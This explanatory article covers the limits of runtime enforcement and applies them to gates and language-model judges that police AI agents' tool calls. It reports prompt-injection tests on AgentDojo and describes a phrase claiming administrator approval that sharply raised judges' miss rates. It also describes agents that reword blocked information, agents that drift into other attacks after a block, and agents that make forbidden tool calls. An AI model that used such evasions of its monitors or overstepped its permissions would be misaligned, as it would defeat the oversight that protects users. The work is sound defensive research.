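A filter can't enforce some requirements even with a perfect model of the world. It can stop a delivery robot from ever hitting a person, but it can't make the robot deliver the parcel, because it can only overrule actions and a robot that stands still takes none. Other requirements, such as never revealing personal information, depend on what a text means, which no exact rule captures.

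### Safety and liveness

If a system violates a *safety property*, the kind of rule that shields enforce, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, such as the valve opening, so no finite record of the system's behaviour can prove a violation. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes safety properties as forbidding a "bad thing" and liveness properties as requiring a "good thing".

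Whether a requirement is a safety property or a liveness property doesn't depend on how much harm a violation would cause. "Never send more than 100 emails" is a safety property even if the 101st email would hurt nobody, and "The pump eventually delivers the drug" is a liveness property even if a patient's life depends on it.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a system and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor sees one run of the system, can't see the future, and must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. If an online seller has just taken a customer's money, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Schneider adds that it makes no material difference if the monitor replaces a forbidden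 action instead of stopping the system.

A deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties. If the seller must deliver within ten days, a violation is certain once the tenth day has passed without delivery. The monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because it can't stop time from passing. A monitor must also be able to work out whether the next action would break the rule. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later corrected parts of the original account and classified the enforceable policies by computability.

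Confidentiality is difficult to enforce for another reason. Whether a program that prints the number 7 has leaked a password depends on what it would have printed if the password had been different, but a monitor can observe only what it did print. Designers therefore enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as Wu and colleagues' rule that a session can't connect to the internet after reading confidential data. Such rules also block harmless communication.

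These limits apply to monitors but not to proofs about the controller. For example, engineers can use a Lyapunov function to prove that a drone will converge to its target, because the proof uses the equations of both the drone and its controller.

### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to language-model agents, using an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. The assistant has three rules:

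- It must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

To enforce the spending cap, the gate must keep a running total, as in Wu and colleagues' transfer example, but a separate one for each recipient and day. The only outside input it needs is a trusted clock. The assistant could still send the full amount to each of ten accounts, because the rule counts each recipient separately. Revocation is even simpler to enforce, since the gate has to record only whether it has happened.

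Half of the email rule is just as easy to enforce, because software can check whether a recipient is on a list. But a message about "the man in flat 4 who had the heart operation" identifies someone without naming them. Recognising this takes a judge, usually a language model, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

### Payments that nobody can take back

Ray's main theorem assumes that the gate has an exact answer to any yes-or-no question its decisions depend on. The gate enforces a rule perfectly if it never lets a violation through and never interferes with an agent that is following the rule. Under this assumption, perfect enforcement is possible exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the actions so far, whether the next action would break the rule.

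If both conditions hold, the gate keeps the necessary record and blocks any action that would break the rule. Conversely, if the rule isn't a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though the agent could still have complied after each step. A gate that never interferes with compliant behaviour has to allow every one of those steps, and therefore the whole violation.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is such a rule. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to decide immediately whether to allow it. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an assistant that was about to get the confirmation.

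More powerful monitors called *edit automata* can hold actions back and release them later. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), they can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, then release both. This works only if the payment can wait, and Ray's gate has no way to hold it.

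In practice, a designer can often change a rule into one that can be enforced. "No payment before confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it exactly, though nobody can then pay first and confirm later. But no such change will make an agent finish its work. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent persuaded by a malicious instruction to give up on a task makes no forbidden tool call, so their filter has nothing to block.

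### Checking the rules in advance

Before switching a gate on, an engineer may want to know whether its rules can ever block anything, since a spending cap with a misplaced condition might never apply. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no program can determine in every case whether a gate's rules can block anything.

If rules have at least two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero, no tool can always tell in advance whether the rules will ever block anything. Such rules can imitate any computer program, blocking an action where the program would halt. A tool that could always tell whether they ever block anything could therefore also tell whether any program ever halts, which is known to be impossible. The gate can still enforce these rules one action at a time.

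The question can be answered if counters only go up, each counter is compared only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's record is separate from the others. With a cap of 100, totals of 101 and one million have the same effect, so the tool has finitely many cases to examine. It also has to examine only one recipient, because the others behave the same way. The check can still take a long time, but it needs only a manageable amount of memory. Daily caps, revocation and "log in before reading" meet these conditions. A cap that subtracts refunds does not, because its counter can go down.

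### Missed violations and false blocks

For the rule about personal information, the gate has to rely on a score from the judge. It blocks every email that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose ten test emails break the rule, with scores of 15, 35, 50, 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 98, and another 100 are harmless. The gate might perform as follows.

| Threshold | Violations missed, out of 10 | Harmless emails blocked, out of 100 |
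|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 4 |
| 35 | 1 | 20 |
| 15 | 0 | 55 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ray uses a classical statistical result by Neyman and Pearson to show that the information a judge has sets a minimum rate of false blocks for each miss rate. A judge that also sees who asked for the email might make fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. As with other small failure rates, the chance of at least one miss grows over a long task.

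A commercial example is the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The system runs a quick first check, then looks again at whatever that check flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The test set contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the miss rates are rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

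A fallible judge can still be better than relying on users to approve each request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests they see. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request partway through a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these requests, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

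### Guarantees that block everything

Conformal prediction, which engineers use to set margins for model error, can also set a judge's threshold. Ray calibrates the threshold on examples of violations. By the same ranking argument as before, a new one has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of scoring below all ten violations in the table above, so a threshold of 15 keeps the miss rate within 10%.

Ten examples of violations are too few for a 5% limit. Even setting the threshold at the lowest of their scores guarantees only a 9% limit, so the procedure sets it below every possible score and blocks everything, which makes the guarantee true but useless. A 5% limit needs at least 19 examples. If the limit is 10% for a whole task with ten actions, Ray's basic method divides it by ten and needs at least 99 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, but those tasks must then resemble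 the ones the agent will face.

Ray compared 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a randomly chosen attacker's goal higher than a randomly chosen user request ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better.

With a 5% limit on misses, the procedure set all 23 judges to block everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges, because each calibration used only half of the 35 attacks, fewer than the 19 examples that a 5% limit requires. The results with a 10% limit are more informative. Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

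The test was also hard because the judges saw only the text of each instruction. An attacker's request to send a payment can look just like a user's, so better judges could not fix this problem. In another experiment, Ray gave judges the same tool call and text, and changed only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 of 123 pairs. One with three billion did so in only 15 pairs and otherwise gave both versions the same score.

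Attackers can also word violations to mislead the judge. Ray added a short phrase to violations saying that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. Calibration on ordinary violations does not cover such an attack, because the altered violations no longer resemble those used for calibration.

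### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Tests on a fixed list of actions don't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. Suppose two assistants behave identically without a gate and get identical scores from a judge. When the gate blocks an email, one assistant gives up and the other rewrites the same information in a form that the judge doesn't recognise. Ray proves that no statistical method can tell the two apart using only records of them running without the gate. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids the problem by assuming the worst permitted action at every step.

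The best gate may therefore need to remember what it has blocked. Ray calculated this exactly for a toy model with two steps. After a block, the second proposal always had the same score, but it was a violation 60% of the time if the first score had been high and 2% if it had been low. With the risk kept within 5%, a gate that remembered the first score blocked an average of 0.55 permitted actions per run, while the best gate with fixed thresholds blocked 1.14.

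Ray then ran a real agent, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a gate. Ray tested two gates, which used different thresholds and judges of different sizes.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

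The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls, harmful or not. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. With the milder gate, attacks fell from 45 to 30, but this drop could be due to chance.

A second run compared the same 389 episodes with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and five only when it was on. With the milder one, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one call sometimes leads the agent into a different attack. Chance may explain some of these cases, because the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs of these episodes. Either way, the judge's score on a fixed list would not have predicted the result. The verifier tax, if it holds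 up, would be another effect of this kind.

### Harms that an exact check can stop

Enforcement also has a limit that better judges and more data would not remove. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient outside filter can reliably tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

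However, many serious harms pass through actions that software can check exactly. Ball and colleagues themselves note that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. A gate can check whether a transfer exceeds a cap or a command deletes a production database, even if a judge may be unable to tell whether an email is manipulative. The phrase about an administrator's approval has no effect on such a gate because it is not part of the gate's input.

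In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested exact rules on customer-service agents. They wrote 45 rules in the proof language Lean and proved that the filter applying them follows their formal meaning. The rules refer only to the present and the past. For example, one requires that the customer has already confirmed the exact exchange. Five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls without the filter and none with it. When the filter explained each refusal, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the filter, a difference that could be due to chance.

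*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that an exact gate made agents safer and more successful, because the actions it blocked would have silently corrupted data and made the task impossible to finish.

But exact rules cover only part of what people want. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language-model judge assessed episodes against the whole written policy. It flagged 9.7% of them without the filter and 6.5% with the filter and its explanations. These figures are approximate because the judge makes mistakes.

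A designer can sometimes replace a vague rule with a stricter exact one. For example, forbidding all email to people who are not on an approved list would stop an assistant from sending them personal information, but it would also stop every harmless message to a new contact. Sankar and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their second test, in which they let agents read data but not change anything. This restriction cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion rate of legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, since many of those tasks involved changing something.

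Rules written for each task can be less restrictive. In Tiffany and colleagues' system, a language model writes the rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker might control. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. These rules excluded 93% to 95% of the AgentDojo attacks even if the attacker had complete control of the agent, and 62% to 85% of attacks on longer tasks. The agents completed almost as many tasks with the rules as without them. The system still needs a judge for questions such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

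A rule also stops only what its author thought to list. In one experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents retrieved from memory a permission that had since been revoked. A fixed rule against dangerous shell commands intervened in only nine of 360 runs, because the old permission mostly led the agents to take actions that the rule did not classify as dangerous.

Having a language model write the rules does not remove this problem. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models preserved the original meaning in only 25% to 34% of their translations into a formal planning language. Sankar and colleagues used a model to draft their rules, then reviewed and corrected them by hand.
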